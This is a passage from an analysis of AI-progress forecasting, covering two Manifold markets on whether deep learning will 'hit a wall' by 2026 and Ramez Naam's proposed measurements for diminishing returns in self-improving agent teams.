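The smaller one, Manifold's *In 2026, will it be apparent deep learning hit a non-transient wall*, will be decided in January 2027 by comparing the best model of 2026 with the best of 2025. Its author promises to answer No if there has been no significant progress and Yes otherwise, but in the title Yes means a wall. Progress in 2026 has been large on almost every benchmark, so the answer should be No according to the title and Yes according to the written rule. The market's price of 21%, from nine traders, is therefore impossible to interpret. The author also leaves "significant" undefined until the benchmarks of 2026 are known.

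Mowshowitz wrote the larger market, Manifold's *By EOY 2026, will it seem as if deep learning hit a wall*, which had 164 traders by September 2024 and stood at 23%. He defines hitting a wall as progress that has "slowed greatly compared to the pace of 2021-2023" and will judge this by the consensus at the end of 2026. One trader pointed out that AI could keep improving steadily and still meet this definition, and another answered that this would be only diminishing returns.

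The definition describes a slowdown, so even a Yes answer would not show that progress had hit a wall. No currently looks much more likely, because Epoch's index has risen faster since the first reasoning models than before them. The latest scores are not explained by one company's lead either. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's newest Fable model on the index in November 2026.

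### What Naam's argument makes testable

Naam treats his doubts about runaway self-improvement as provisional and ends his October essay with things to track. His argument depends on three quantities that companies could publish regularly: how long a research task models can complete without help, how many more experiments researchers run as they use more tokens, and how much better large teams of agents do than small teams on hard problems. The figures for the first two come from inside OpenAI, so outsiders depend on the company to keep releasing them.

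Naam distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns for teams of agents. If output grows as the square root of input, doubling output takes four times the input. With an exponent of 0.2, it takes 32 times. Under logarithmic returns, every tenfold increase in input brings the same gain. Under still weaker returns, each tenfold increase brings a smaller gain, or output reaches a ceiling, which is the only one of these cases that is a wall.

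It takes more than two measurements to tell whether adding agents brings steady gains, shrinking gains or none. Suppose a company gave the same problems to 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. Gains of five points at each tenfold increase would mean logarithmic returns. Gains of five, three and two would mean weaker returns, perhaps approaching a ceiling. Gains of five, zero and zero would suggest that this way of organising agents had reached its limit on those problems. The experiment would be expensive with the largest numbers of agents, but it would take days instead of years. Other laboratories would then have to try their own ways of dividing the work to show that the limit wasn't due to poor coordination.

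In his September essay, he also found no sign that AI progress was accelerating, which anyone can check against the public index. If METR's estimate for Anthropic held for the whole frontier, the index would rise by about 27 points a year instead of 14. The scores projected from the two rates would differ by about six points after six months, slightly more than the likely error in the difference between two scores, and by about 13 points after a year.
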